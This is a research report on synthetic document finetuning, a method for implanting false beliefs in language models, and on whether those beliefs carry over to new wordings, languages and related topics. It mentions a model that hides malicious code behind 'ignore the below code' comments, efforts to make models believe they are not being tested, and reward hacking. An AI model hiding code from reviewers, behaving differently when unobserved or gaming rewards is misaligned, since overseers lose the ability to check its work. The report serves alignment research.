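# Do beliefs implanted with synthetic documents generalise to new question wordings and related topics?

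## How beliefs are implanted with synthetic documents, and what it would mean for them to generalise

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model treats as true. Researchers choose a claim, usually a false one, and have a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, as if the claim were true. They then train the target model to predict the next word in these documents, which is also how it learned most of what it knows. If the training works, the model asserts the claim in ordinary conversation without being told to.

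A model that learns the implanted claim may not generalise it. It may give the new answer to questions that resemble its training documents, but still give the old answer to questions on related topics or in tasks where the claim matters but isn't mentioned.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They took most of the procedure from earlier work by Greenblatt and colleagues and by Marks and colleagues. In one of their tests, which serves as the example here, the implanted claim is that cakes bake at 450°F. The reference claim is the true statement it is meant to replace, that cakes bake at 350°F.

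The cake claim combines several pieces of bad advice. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reuses it, and in its version professional bakers also use frozen butter and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to the batter. A model could in principle believe the claim about oven temperature but not the one about butter.

A researcher can get a model to say 450°F by putting the claim in the prompt, or by editing the model's weights directly so that the phrase about the best temperature for cakes leads to a different number. Both methods are quicker and take less work than SDF. The advantage of SDF is that the model learns the claim the way it learned most of what it knows, from many documents that contain no instructions on how to answer questions.

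### From one claim to forty thousand documents

The process starts with a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It contains background, supporting reasons and some of the consequences. Slocum and colleagues explain that a false claim on its own leaves its consequences unclear. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the year might have a different length, or something might keep it the same. The universe context can specify which.

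Wang and colleagues write these descriptions in pairs, one for the implanted claim and one for the reference claim, and generate their test questions automatically from each pair. The training texts and the tests therefore share a source, which may make good test results weaker evidence that the belief generalises.

A language model extracts key facts from the universe context. These are short statements such as "professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F". It then lists types of document that might naturally mention each fact, such as a culinary-school syllabus or a review of commercial ovens. It expands each type into ideas for particular documents and writes several documents for each idea. The pipeline in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) has 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact, 40 ideas per type and one to ten documents per idea, which gives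 33,000 ideas and at least as many documents.

The variety is deliberate because it appears to help a model apply a claim to related topics, but language models are not naturally good at producing it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reports in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* that its synthetic texts at one point contained the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times.

In the last step, revision, the writing model criticises each draft and rewrites it to remove leftovers such as "[Name here]" and any sentence that reveals the true fact. Wang and colleagues originally reported that this step made a very large difference. In June 2025 they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts contradicted it and revision was fixing those contradictions. With the bug fixed, revision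 gives a more modest benefit.

Slocum and colleagues mostly worked with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available chat model with 70 billion parameters. For each claim, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), or about 20 million tokens in total. Generating the documents for one claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost around $80. They used LoRA, a common method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the model's weights instead of adjusting all of them.

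A model trained only on cake documents starts to bring up cakes in answers to unrelated questions. Researchers use the term salience for how readily the claim comes up when the context does not ask for it. To reduce salience, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 ordinary web pages into the training data and put a short fixed tag in front of every synthetic document. They masked the tag, meaning that training never scored the model on predicting it. The model therefore learns to produce cake documents when it sees the tag, which ordinary conversations do not contain. It still answers 450°F to a direct question.

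Whether low salience is desirable depends on the purpose. Apollo Research wanted models to act on what they had learned without a reminder, so it dropped the tag and, in some experiments, the web pages too. "SDF" therefore refers to a family of methods, and differences between them may explain some of the disagreement between studies about how far a claim generalises.

### Why anyone would do this

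Much of the interest in implanting beliefs comes from testing. Safety researchers build model organisms, which are models with a known flaw or belief, to study how the flaw works or to check whether an auditor can find it. Implanted beliefs could also help when a model behaves well only because it notices it is being tested. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes making the model believe that it is not in a test as one way around this problem.

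Others want to replace a model's hazardous knowledge with false information. Wang and colleagues trained a model on wrong instructions for making ricin and methamphetamine, among other things. When they got past its refusals with a long adversarial prompt, it almost always gave the wrong instructions. Synthetic documents can also be used to teach models principles. A Model Spec is the text in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing their own Model Spec before the usual training in good conduct. Two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

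These uses require different degrees of generalisation. A false recipe for ricin works if the model gives it whenever someone asks for the recipe. A model's belief that it is not being tested has to affect its behaviour even when nobody mentions testing, and a principle is of little use unless the model applies it in situations that no document described.

### Some claims are harder to implant than others

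Slocum and colleagues sort their claims into four plausibility categories by how badly each claim conflicts with the model's existing knowledge. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the model's original training data ends.

| Category | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | False events too recent for the training data to contradict | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
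| Before the knowledge cutoff | Conceivable but false events that the training data contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Technical falsehoods that sound right until someone checks | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Claims in conflict with basic scientific, historical or everyday knowledge | Cakes bake at 450°F |

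Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between categories are rough. Nine of the 24 claims in their main experiments count as egregious, a category that includes the cake claim as well as the claims that the Berlin Wall was a Western fabrication and that 2+2 gives different results in different places. Most people would find the bad baking advice easier to believe than either of the others. Wang and colleagues had used three categories, with no "subtle" one, while Sutradhar and Roger kept all four for a bank of roughly ten thousand false claims. An average over "egregious" claims can therefore mean somewhat different things in different studies.

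### Three meanings of "generalise"

The word covers at least three questions, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The first kind of generalisation is to differently worded questions about the same claim. The documents are in English and read like articles, but a user might ask in Korean how hot the oven should be for a sponge cake, or might offer 350°F and 450°F as options in a quiz.

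Generalisation can also refer to the method working across claims, rather than to a belief within a particular model. A pipeline that works for cakes may or may not work for gravity or the golfer, and finding out means repeating the whole procedure with a new universe context for each claim. Sutradhar and Roger study an unusual version in which they train one model on documents about thousands of claims, each document preceded by its claim in the prompt, and then give the model a claim it never trained on.

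In the most demanding sense, a belief generalises if it also affects how the model handles related topics and tasks. Slocum and colleagues asked their models to write code for a smart oven, discuss temperature-related safety protocols in commercial bakery kitchens, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. None of these is a direct question about how hot to bake a cake, but a model that believed the claim would still set the smart oven to 450°F and might expect the bakery's ovens to wear out sooner.

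Whether a question tests rewording or spread depends on what the documents contain. A universe context is designed to include consequences of the claim. If one of the resulting documents describes how 450°F wears out oven parts, a question about bakery maintenance tests recall of that document in new words. To show spread, a study needs to test consequences held out of the training documents, and checking 40,000 documents for stray mentions is tedious.

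### What researchers mean by belief

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and add that it remains uncertain whether language models have beliefs in a meaningful sense. Sutradhar and Roger similarly say that a model believes a fact if it behaves as if it does. This report uses "belief" only in this behavioural sense, which implies nothing about experience.

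The definition doesn't specify how wide the range of contexts must be. Slocum and colleagues try to make this more precise with what they call belief depth, which has three parts. The first two concern behaviour: the model should use the claim in related tasks and reasoning, and it should keep to the claim under scrutiny and direct challenge. The third is that the model's internal activity on the claim should resemble its activity on its genuine knowledge.

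Most studies summarise the behavioural side as a belief rate, the share of scored answers that agree with the implanted claim. Slocum and colleagues have another language model judge whether an answer fits the implanted or the reference claim, and they discard ambiguous answers. If 45 of a hundred answers about cakes fit the implanted claim of 450°F, 15 fit the reference claim of 350°F and 40 are too vague to call, the belief rate is 75% without the vague answers and 45% with them. Sutradhar and Roger use a stricter rule suited to their set-up, and count an answer as a failure if the model follows the claim but names the prompt as its source.

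### Four explanations for the same answer

A trained model says that a sponge cake needs 450°F. That answer alone is compatible with quite different accounts of what the training did.

The model may be reciting its training documents. Thousands of them put 450°F near words like "oven" and "cake", so a question containing those words produces the same continuation. If so, the belief rate should fall as questions differ more from the documents in wording and format, and the model should miss consequences that no document states. Its answers should also repeat invented details from the documents, and they do. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a made-up theory that traders are unconsciously drawn to Fibonacci ratios. When they asked it which courses a finance degree should require, it recommended psychology and neuroscience, citing the theory's fictional discoverer and a 23% improvement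 at a fictional hedge fund. Somebody who sincerely believed the theory would probably cite the same evidence, though, so these details are weaker evidence of recitation than they seem.

A second possibility is that the model recalls the claim in any wording, but only when something in the question cues it. Such a model answers 450°F when asked in English or Korean, but writes smart-oven code with a default of 350°F. Apollo Research describes this as one of the biggest hurdles in its work. Its models had clearly learned the information when questioned directly, but it didn't affect their reasoning or actions on later tasks. A low belief rate on a task therefore need not mean that the implanting failed, since the model may have learned the claim but not recalled it during that task.

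Role-play is harder to rule out. The model might treat its training as a standing instruction to talk as though the claim were true. If it role-played well, it could cope with new wordings, work out consequences nobody has written down and set the oven to 450°F, so nearly all the tests of spread would give the same results as if it believed the claim. But it should drop the claim when someone tells it that its training contained a falsehood and asks what it really thinks. Researchers test for role-play with such challenges, and with control prompts that tell a model that hasn't been trained on the documents to pretend.

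Finally, the model may treat 450°F much as it used to treat 350°F. It would then use the figure unprompted, defend it against weak objections, and give it up when shown evidence good enough to shift its other beliefs. A model that kept the figure against every argument would not be treating it as ordinary knowledge. Models also don't usually apply ordinary knowledge every time it could be relevant. For example, a model that can state that cakes bake at 350°F may not use that fact when estimating a bakery's repair bill. The fair benchmark for a trained model's use of 450°F is therefore how often the original model uses 350°F on the same question.

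One model can fit more than one of these accounts. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law, and the model used that law to solve a physics problem. They then showed it both the true and the false account and asked it to reason about which was more likely true, a test they call Generative Distinguish. The same model picked the inverse square law. A model can also retain the old knowledge after it adopts the new claim. In a transcript from Slocum and colleagues, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, trained on the cake documents, mentions 350°F unprompted, acknowledges that it is common advice, and settles on 450°F.

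Which account is right matters in practice. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training task to collect reward without doing the task) is acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably. But when later training taught them to reward hack, they still became broadly misaligned, which the documents were meant to prevent.

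### There is no agreed answer key

All of this assumes that somebody knows what a model should say about bakeries once it believes that cakes bake at 450°F. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody knows this. Changing one fact in a model is a case of belief revision, the question of how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs when it learns something new. Philosophers have worked on this question for decades without agreeing on a single theory.

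One difficulty is that a new fact is usually compatible with several different worlds. Hase and colleagues give the example of learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, which could mean that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. The cake claim is similarly ambiguous. Bakers at 450°F may take their cakes out much sooner, use a wetter batter, or sell darker cakes to people who prefer them, and each possibility has different implications for ovens, fuel bills and cookbooks. With more drastic claims, it is hard even to list the possibilities. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, we would have to decide whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

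An odd answer from a trained model might also be a sensible inference from something else it believes, since two agents can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence if they started from different assumptions. In addition, many links between facts are matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much.

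Hase and colleagues also doubt that models always have beliefs of the relevant kind to revise. On one view, a language model simulates the many authors in its training data, and holds beliefs only on behalf of whichever character it is simulating. An edit might then change one character's beliefs but not another's, which is close to the role-play account above. On another view, the model is more like a database whose entries need not agree, which is closer to recitation. Against both views, they point out that chat models get further training that rewards truthful and consistent answers, which pushes them towards a single point of view, though nobody knows how far. So when a claim fails to spread, the implanting method may be at fault, the model may be generally poor at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may only have been imitating its sources.

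To test edits against known correct answers, they trained a small language model from scratch on sentences about people and their properties, with known dependencies between the properties. For example, having studied at a school of architecture makes a person more likely to be an architect. They then fitted a Bayesian statistical model to the same data to calculate the exact probability that each related fact should have after an edit. The edited language models consistently failed to match those probabilities. Each edit was a conventional one, a brief adjustment on a single statement, so the result does not directly apply to training on 40,000 documents that discuss a claim from many angles.

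Universe contexts partly answer the objection. Each describes one of the possible worlds, so the model need not guess whether cakes baked at 450°F come out sooner or darker. But the documents may then state any consequence that the context settles, so those consequences can no longer be used to test whether the belief generalises. The broad direction of an answer is most of what remains testable. Slocum and colleagues therefore ask their judge only whether an answer better fits the world where cakes bake at 450°F or the one where they bake at 350°F, not whether the model has revised its other beliefs as it should.

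## The same claim asked in different words, formats and languages

Wang and colleagues ran the main test of whether an implanted belief survives when the question changes form. They asked their models about each implanted claim in four forms, all fairly different from the news articles and textbook passages the models had trained on.

### Four ways to ask about a cake

Two of the forms are multiple-choice questions (MCQs). The cake questions in the table are illustrations, not items from the study.

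| Test | What the model gets | A cake question in this form |
|---|---|---|
| MCQ Knowledge | Four options, one of which fits the implanted claim. The true answer may not be among them | At what temperature do professional bakers bake cakes: 375°F, 400°F, 425°F or 450°F? |
| MCQ Distinguish | A choice that includes the true answer and the implanted one | At what temperature do professional bakers bake cakes: 350°F or 450°F? |
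| Open-Ended Belief | A question with no options. Another language model judges which account the answer fits | I'm making a sponge cake tonight. How should I set the oven? |
| Generative Distinguish | Both universe contexts in full, with a request to reason about which is more likely to be true | Here are two descriptions of how professionals bake cakes. Which is more likely to be true, and why? |

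Wang and colleagues ran these tests on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from the reasoning model R1. On the first three tests, training moved the answers towards the implanted claim in every plausibility category. On Generative Distinguish, the models were better at telling the true account from the false one, especially when the claim was implausible.

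Measured belief can differ greatly between forms of a question. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They report a Generative Distinguish score near zero, meaning that the model nearly always recognised the claim as false when it compared it with the true account. Yet when prompted to write malicious code, the same model sometimes used such comments to hide it. Slocum and colleagues implanted a similar claim in Llama 3.3 70B, and about 80% of the open-ended answers they scored agreed with it. The comparison is loose because the models and documents differ, but it suggests that a belief rate means little unless the form of the question is reported with it.

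### What changes from one form to the next

When choosing the forms, Wang and colleagues considered whether the question alerts the model that the claim might be fake and whether the model can reason in writing before it answers. An ordinary open-ended question about sponge cake gives no hint that anything is wrong, while Generative Distinguish gives a very strong hint and also asks for reasoning.

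They expect both conditions to hold in most real uses. An agent working on a long task may come across information that points to the truth, think about it, and drop the implanted claim. On this view, Generative Distinguish is the test closest to deployment, even though no user would type such a question.

The four forms don't separate the two conditions cleanly. Compared with the sponge-cake question, Generative Distinguish adds a request for reasoning, a warning that one account is false, and several paragraphs stating the true account. Any of these could cause a lower score.

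Other experiments test extra reasoning and access to the true account separately. Slocum and colleagues varied how long the reasoning model Qwen3-32B thought before answering, from no thinking steps to about 1,200 tokens, and told it throughout to consider whether its knowledge was reliable. More thinking did not consistently lower belief in the six claims they tried, either on open-ended questions or when the model saw both the true and false accounts. Wang and colleagues put the true universe context in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's question. This reversed the answers on MCQ Distinguish but lowered the open-ended scores only a little. So neither extra reasoning nor the presence of the true account seems to reduce belief much on its own. The explicit request to compare the accounts may matter more, or the large drops in belief may be limited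 to a few claims that models reject when they make the comparison.

### The model that believed in inverse cube gravity

One of those claims is about gravity. Under the true law, the attraction between two bodies is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The implanted law has r³ in place of r², so doubling the distance would cut the force to an eighth.

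When a physics problem gave no hint of doubt about the law, Wang and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku applied the inverse cube formula, which required more than repeating a sentence. But on Generative Distinguish, it chose the inverse square law.

The simplest reading is that training added a new answer without removing the old one. When a physics problem requires a formula for gravity, the model now most readily produces the one with r³. The side-by-side comparison cues the large amount the model learned about inverse square gravity in pretraining, and also gives it something to reason about. Under an inverse cube law, a planet in a circular orbit would spiral inwards or outwards after the slightest disturbance, so the false account conflicts with the existence of the solar system. There is no equally decisive argument against baking a cake at 450°F.

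Slocum and colleagues found much the same split in Llama 3.3 70B, so the result is not limited to one Claude model. Llama used the inverse cube law of gravity in physics problems but identified it as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Under the behavioural definition of belief, neither model quite believes the law, although both would pass a test of only physics problems.

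A high score on Generative Distinguish is harder to interpret than a low one. In this test, the model sees the universe context behind its training documents. Wang and colleagues found that a million tokens of reworded universe contexts raised the score about as much as a million tokens of synthetic documents, so a model might favour the false account partly because it looks familiar. A high score could also reflect role-play, since a model not trained on the documents can score 100% on all four tests when told to pretend.

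### How the scoring moves the numbers

Multiple-choice scores should be compared with an untrained model's score rather than with the 25% that guessing among four options would give. Wang and colleagues' untrained models scored above 25% on MCQ Knowledge because the wording of a question sometimes gave away the intended answer. If an untrained model scores 45% and a trained one 85%, training accounts for 40 points rather than the full 60 above guessing.

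For recent events, MCQ Distinguish can count a model as agreeing with the implanted claim before any training. Wang and colleagues picked newsworthy events, which tend to be surprising, so the false versions often looked more likely to a model trained on neither version. In one pair, President Trump announces an AI project worth $500 billion in the true version and $5 billion in the false one. An untrained model might well choose the smaller sum.

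Refusals affect the open-ended scores. Asked about recent events, a model often declines to answer because it treats the event as later than its knowledge cutoff. The trained models did this around 20% of the time and the untrained ones around 50%, and Wang and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores. Suppose each model gets 100 questions. The trained model answers 80 and agrees with the implanted claim in 72, while the untrained model answers 50 and agrees in 30. The reported scores would be 90% and 60%. As shares of all 100 questions, they would be 72% and 30%, a larger gap, so in this example leaving out the refusals makes the training look less effective than it was. The fall in refusals is also an effect of the training, because the trained model now treats the event as within its knowledge.

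Slocum and colleagues' decision to drop ambiguous answers is a more serious matter, because their instructions to the judge define the category broadly. An answer can count as ambiguous if it includes substantial facts from either account, apparently meaning a mixture of the two, or if it includes invented details that match neither. The score could therefore exclude an answer that home cooks use 350°F but professionals use 450°F, even though the model may hold both beliefs at once. It could also exclude an answer that cupcakes need 475°F, even though the model may be generalising from the implanted belief.

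In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) counted ambiguous answers as a separate category. They trained small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts that repeated false answers to general-knowledge questions, such as that hockey players hit a ball rather than a puck. The method resembles SDF but is simpler and has no universe context. When nearly all the training texts were false, more than 55% of answers were false, rising to about 64% in the largest model. Typically 25% to 35% of answers were ambiguous, whatever the share of false texts. Excluding these answers would raise the belief rate considerably.

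Churina and colleagues also used a measure that needs no judge. For each question they took the log-probability the model assigned to the true answer and subtracted the log-probability it assigned to the false one:

ΔLL = log p(true answer | question) − log p(false answer | question)

A negative result means that the model prefers the false answer. The measure gives a result for every question, even when the model's written answer is vague. It adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in an answer, which puts longer answers at a disadvantage, but comparing results for the same question before and after training removes much of that bias. Using it assumes that only the two answers the researchers wrote are worth comparing.

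### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes nearly all of its words but keeps its meaning. Wang and colleagues translated their tests into several languages and got roughly the same results. Slocum and colleagues translated their open-ended questions into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Their models were trained on the claims only in English documents, yet belief was as high in these languages as in English.

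This is good evidence against the simplest kind of recitation, because a Korean question contains none of the English words that surround 450°F in the documents. The model must have linked the claim to something both languages share, presumably the topic.

The multiple-choice version is a weaker test because the figures 350°F and 450°F look the same in every language. A harder test would ask in Korean for the oven temperature in Celsius. The model would have to answer with roughly 232°C, whereas most recipes give about 180°C.

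However, asking in other languages doesn't show whether a model believes the claim or is only playing along. Slocum and colleagues also tested models that had the claim only in their system prompt, and these carried it into other languages just as well.

Churina and colleagues found less consistent transfer to Russian. As training went on, correct answers became rarer in both English and Russian. The models increasingly gave the false answer in English, but in Russian more of their answers were ambiguous. The training had damaged the old knowledge in Russian without reliably replacing it with the new claim. A trained native speaker translated the questions by hand, so poor translation is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

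Several differences could explain why implanted beliefs carried over to Russian for Slocum and colleagues but not here. Their Llama model has ten times as many parameters as the largest of these Qwen models. It was also trained on whole documents that gave background and reasons, while the Qwen models were trained on short texts that repeated an answer. Some of the questions are also about what something is called, such as the object that hockey players hit or the inability to sleep. A false belief about a name may be partly a belief about an English word, and it's not obvious whether it should carry over to the Russian word.

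### Learning from articles, answering questions

In SDF, researchers train a model on documents and then test it mostly with questions. Other finetuning research suggests that this should work badly. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran nearly 4,000 finetuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash to find out when a model retains new facts. They varied the format of the facts while holding the amount of rewording constant. Question-and-answer pairs were among the best formats for training, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst, even though articles are far more common in pretraining data.

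In one experiment, researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 Wikipedia articles about the weather and sport of 2024, making 40 passes through the set. They then asked exam-style questions about facts in the articles, such as the heat index recorded in a particular Philippine town on a particular day. The model got 11% right. This may be partly because models often can't retrieve a fact from the middle of a long document when asked for it directly, which earlier researchers called a random access limitation.

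Scale probably explains the conflict with SDF. Zhao and colleagues used datasets of around 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the usual range for commercial finetuning, and warned that much larger ones should behave differently. Slocum and colleagues found that claims typically take hold between one and five million tokens. That is at least ten times as much text, all about a single claim, whereas a model in the Gemini experiments had to learn between 20 and 4,000 facts at once. A heat index that appears once in a long article is easy to miss, but the oven temperature is prominent in each of 40,000 documents, including syllabuses, equipment reviews and interviews with pastry chefs.

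Slocum and colleagues' comparison of formats fits this explanation. They trained models on synthetic conversations about a claim, rather than documents, and the question-and-answer format gave no clear advantage at this scale. The conversations worked as well as the documents when the model learned to predict both sides, and less well when it learned to predict only the assistant's replies, as is standard.

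Zhao and colleagues also found that models retain numbers less well than categories. That might make the oven temperature harder to implant than the frozen butter, unless 40,000 documents are enough to remove this difference too.

### The reversal curse

The order in which a sentence presents a fact can matter as much as the format. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Their experiment, which *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes in detail, used invented celebrities so that models could not draw on facts from pretraining. The name always came first for one group of celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first for another. When the researchers gave a trained model the second half of such a sentence and tested it on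 the first half, the correct answer was no more likely than a random one.

Later work traced part of the problem to how models learn. Most language models predict each word only from the words before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which works this way, with GLM, which has a different training objective. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero, and a modified finetuning method then raised Llama's accuracy by around 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the architecture and trained on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, this did far better than standard training on reversal tasks. They also argued that more data alone would not solve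 the problem, because most facts are rare even in a corpus the size of the internet. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues still listed the reversal curse among the reasons finetuned models reason poorly with new facts.

SDF probably avoids much of the problem without fixing it. When thousands of documents discuss a claim, some will state it in each direction. For example, the implanted theory about traders and Fibonacci ratios comes with a fictional discoverer, Dr Elena Marconi. One document may say that Marconi discovered the effect and another that the effect was the work of Marconi, so the model can learn both versions directly. None of the four standard tests takes a detail that the documents give in only one order and asks for it in the other, which would be more informative.

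### Does the wording matter on its own?

No SDF study appears to have changed only a question's wording while keeping its format fixed. The four question forms used by Wang and colleagues differ in wording, number of options, prompt length and how much they hint at a falsehood. Translation comes closest, but it also changes the language.

Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents in lay terms, which lowered belief on some tests. The effect was clearest when the trained model had to compare the two universe contexts, which are full of technical language. This is consistent with a claim being easier to recall in the vocabulary in which the model learned it. But the rewritten documents were also more generic, so vocabulary may not be the cause.

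Churina and colleagues included a paraphrase among their ten question formats. The direct question asks for the name of the rubber object that hockey players hit back and forth, and the paraphrase asks which rubber item they strike repeatedly during a game. Other formats include fill-in-the-blank, yes-or-no, and answering in JSON, a structured data format. However, they had expanded their training texts into the same range of formats, so the paraphrase was not properly held out from training.

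In the hockey example, the model answered "puck" in every format before training. After training, it answered "ball" to the direct question and to a true-or-false version, but when asked to reply in JSON or with a plain yes or no, it often gave a long or malformed answer instead. A scorer looking for the word "ball" would record this as a failure to generalise, although the model may only have become worse at following instructions.

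A cleaner experiment on the cake model would need only a few dozen open-ended questions about oven temperature, some phrased much like the documents and others using slang, roundabout descriptions or misspellings. The original model should get the same questions, because it may not answer 350°F every time either.

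## Different kinds of claim: plausibility, subject and claims never trained on

Most of the examples so far come from the cake and gravity claims, which are among the hardest to implant. SDF works on claims about many subjects, but less well the more a claim conflicts with what the model has already learned.

### Implausible claims are harder to implant

Wang and colleagues tested twelve claims, four in each of three plausibility categories. One claim about an event after the model's knowledge cutoff was that a Jeju Air plane landed safely at Muan, South Korea, in December 2024. In fact it crashed, killing 179 of the 181 people aboard. One claim about an event before the cutoff was that a Delaware judge upheld Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla, when she had struck it down. The egregious claims were the ones about cakes, gravity, a new dwarf planet, and sums whose results depend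 on where you are. Belief, as measured by Generative Distinguish, fell from each category to the next less plausible one.

Slocum and colleagues found a similar pattern with their 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B. The trained models used most of the claims consistently in practical tasks, but were less consistent with the egregious ones. The models also abandoned some of the egregious claims when the researchers told them to doubt what they had learned.

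More training text partly makes up for low plausibility. After 10,000 documents, the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff already scored high on open-ended questions and MCQ Distinguish, while scores for the egregious claims kept improving up to 40,000. Results for the egregious claims also depended more on variety in the documents. When Slocum and colleagues used only 2,000 different documents and repeated them to keep the amount of training constant, the more plausible claims did just as well, but belief in the egregious claim that reviewers skip code after an "ignore" comment fell from 80% to 50%.

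The same split appeared when they labelled every training document as a synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. The label weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. This may be because the model already has a strong belief about gravity to return to, but no comparable belief about a vote in Kansas.

Reasoning doesn't reliably lead models to the truth either. Qwen3-32B switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth on egregious claims and to the falsehood on more plausible ones.

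### Plausible to whom?

Researchers assigned these categories by their own judgement, which may not match the model's. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tested three of the claims that Wang and colleagues call egregious on two small Llama 3 models. It used a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to estimate the probability that each model assigned to each claim. The table gives the estimates before and after training, where 1 means certainly true.

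| Claim | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bad baking advice | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet discovered in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |

By this measure, the dwarf planet was not an egregious claim for either model. This makes sense, since astronomers do find such objects and there is no strong reason to rule out another. Surprisingly, both models initially gave more credence to arithmetic that varies by place than to bad baking advice, though the probe may not measure belief in the arithmetic claim accurately. The number of training documents also differed, from 40,000 about cakes to 80,000 about arithmetic, so the final scores don't show which claim was easier to implant.

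Slocum and colleagues looked for a better way to predict success from the untrained model. They first asked it to rate each of the 24 claims from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), which predicted the results only weakly. They then gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the log-probability it assigned to the false one. To relate this score to the belief rate after training, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

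predicted belief rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z rises in proportion to the score, and the curve keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. On most tests, the log-probability accounted for around 60% of the variation between claims (r² near 0.6).

The curve is useful in practice because asking a few multiple-choice questions takes far less work than generating 40,000 documents. But it predicts the final belief rate, not how much training changed that rate. The prediction can therefore be correct for claims about recent events that scored high before training, even if the documents added little.

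### Does the subject matter?

Subject and plausibility go together in the list of 24 claims, so the results can't show whether subject matters separately. Six of the ten claims about events before and after the cutoff concern politics, such as the collapse of a coalition in Estonia or the abandonment of President Trump's tariffs. The 14 subtle and egregious claims are about such things as physics, geography, children's dreams and the speed of bees, and none is about current politics. (One of the political entries, on the attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes what really happened, so the list may give the wrong version there.)

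The two groups also differ in how easily a model could check them by reasoning. A model can work out that inverse cube gravity would make planetary orbits unstable, but not how Kansas voted in August 2022. So the egregious claims may do worse because they are implausible, because of their subjects, or because some are easier to refute by reasoning.

Separating the effects of plausibility and subject would take claims on the same subject at every level of plausibility. Sutradhar and Roger's bank of claims comes close. Its physics claims include an egregious one (light travels slower than sound in air), a subtle one (Newton's *Principia* stated his second law as F = ma), one about an event before the cutoff (CERN announced too low a mass for the Higgs boson) and one about an event after it (CERN discovered a "chrono force"). However, they report results by plausibility category rather than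 by subject, and their main behavioural tests use 25 claims, while the bank covers 31 subject areas.

No SDF study appears to have isolated the effect of a claim's subject. Le-Cascarino's *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal* breaks down results by theme, but has only 34 questions across all themes. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares SDF on factual claims with finetuning on liberal and conservative conversations, so the training method changes along with the subject. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) has a more suitable set of 540 claims, covering eight subjects and four levels of plausibility, with 129 to 143 claims at each level. It studies false beliefs in networks of AI agents, but an SDF study could use the same design.

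### One model for any claim

Sutradhar and Roger tried to train a single model to believe any claim they put in a tag in its prompt, so that they wouldn't need a new training run for each claim. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 first wrote 10,280 false claims in 31 subject areas, from astronomy to roads and video games. Other Claude models then wrote a universe context and several hundred documents for each claim that was used. Some documents state the claim outright or elaborate on it, while others take it for granted or mention it in passing.

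During training, each document follows a masked tag containing the claim it is about. The training data therefore contains many different claims, each repeatedly followed by text that treats it as common knowledge. The main model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 of the false claims.

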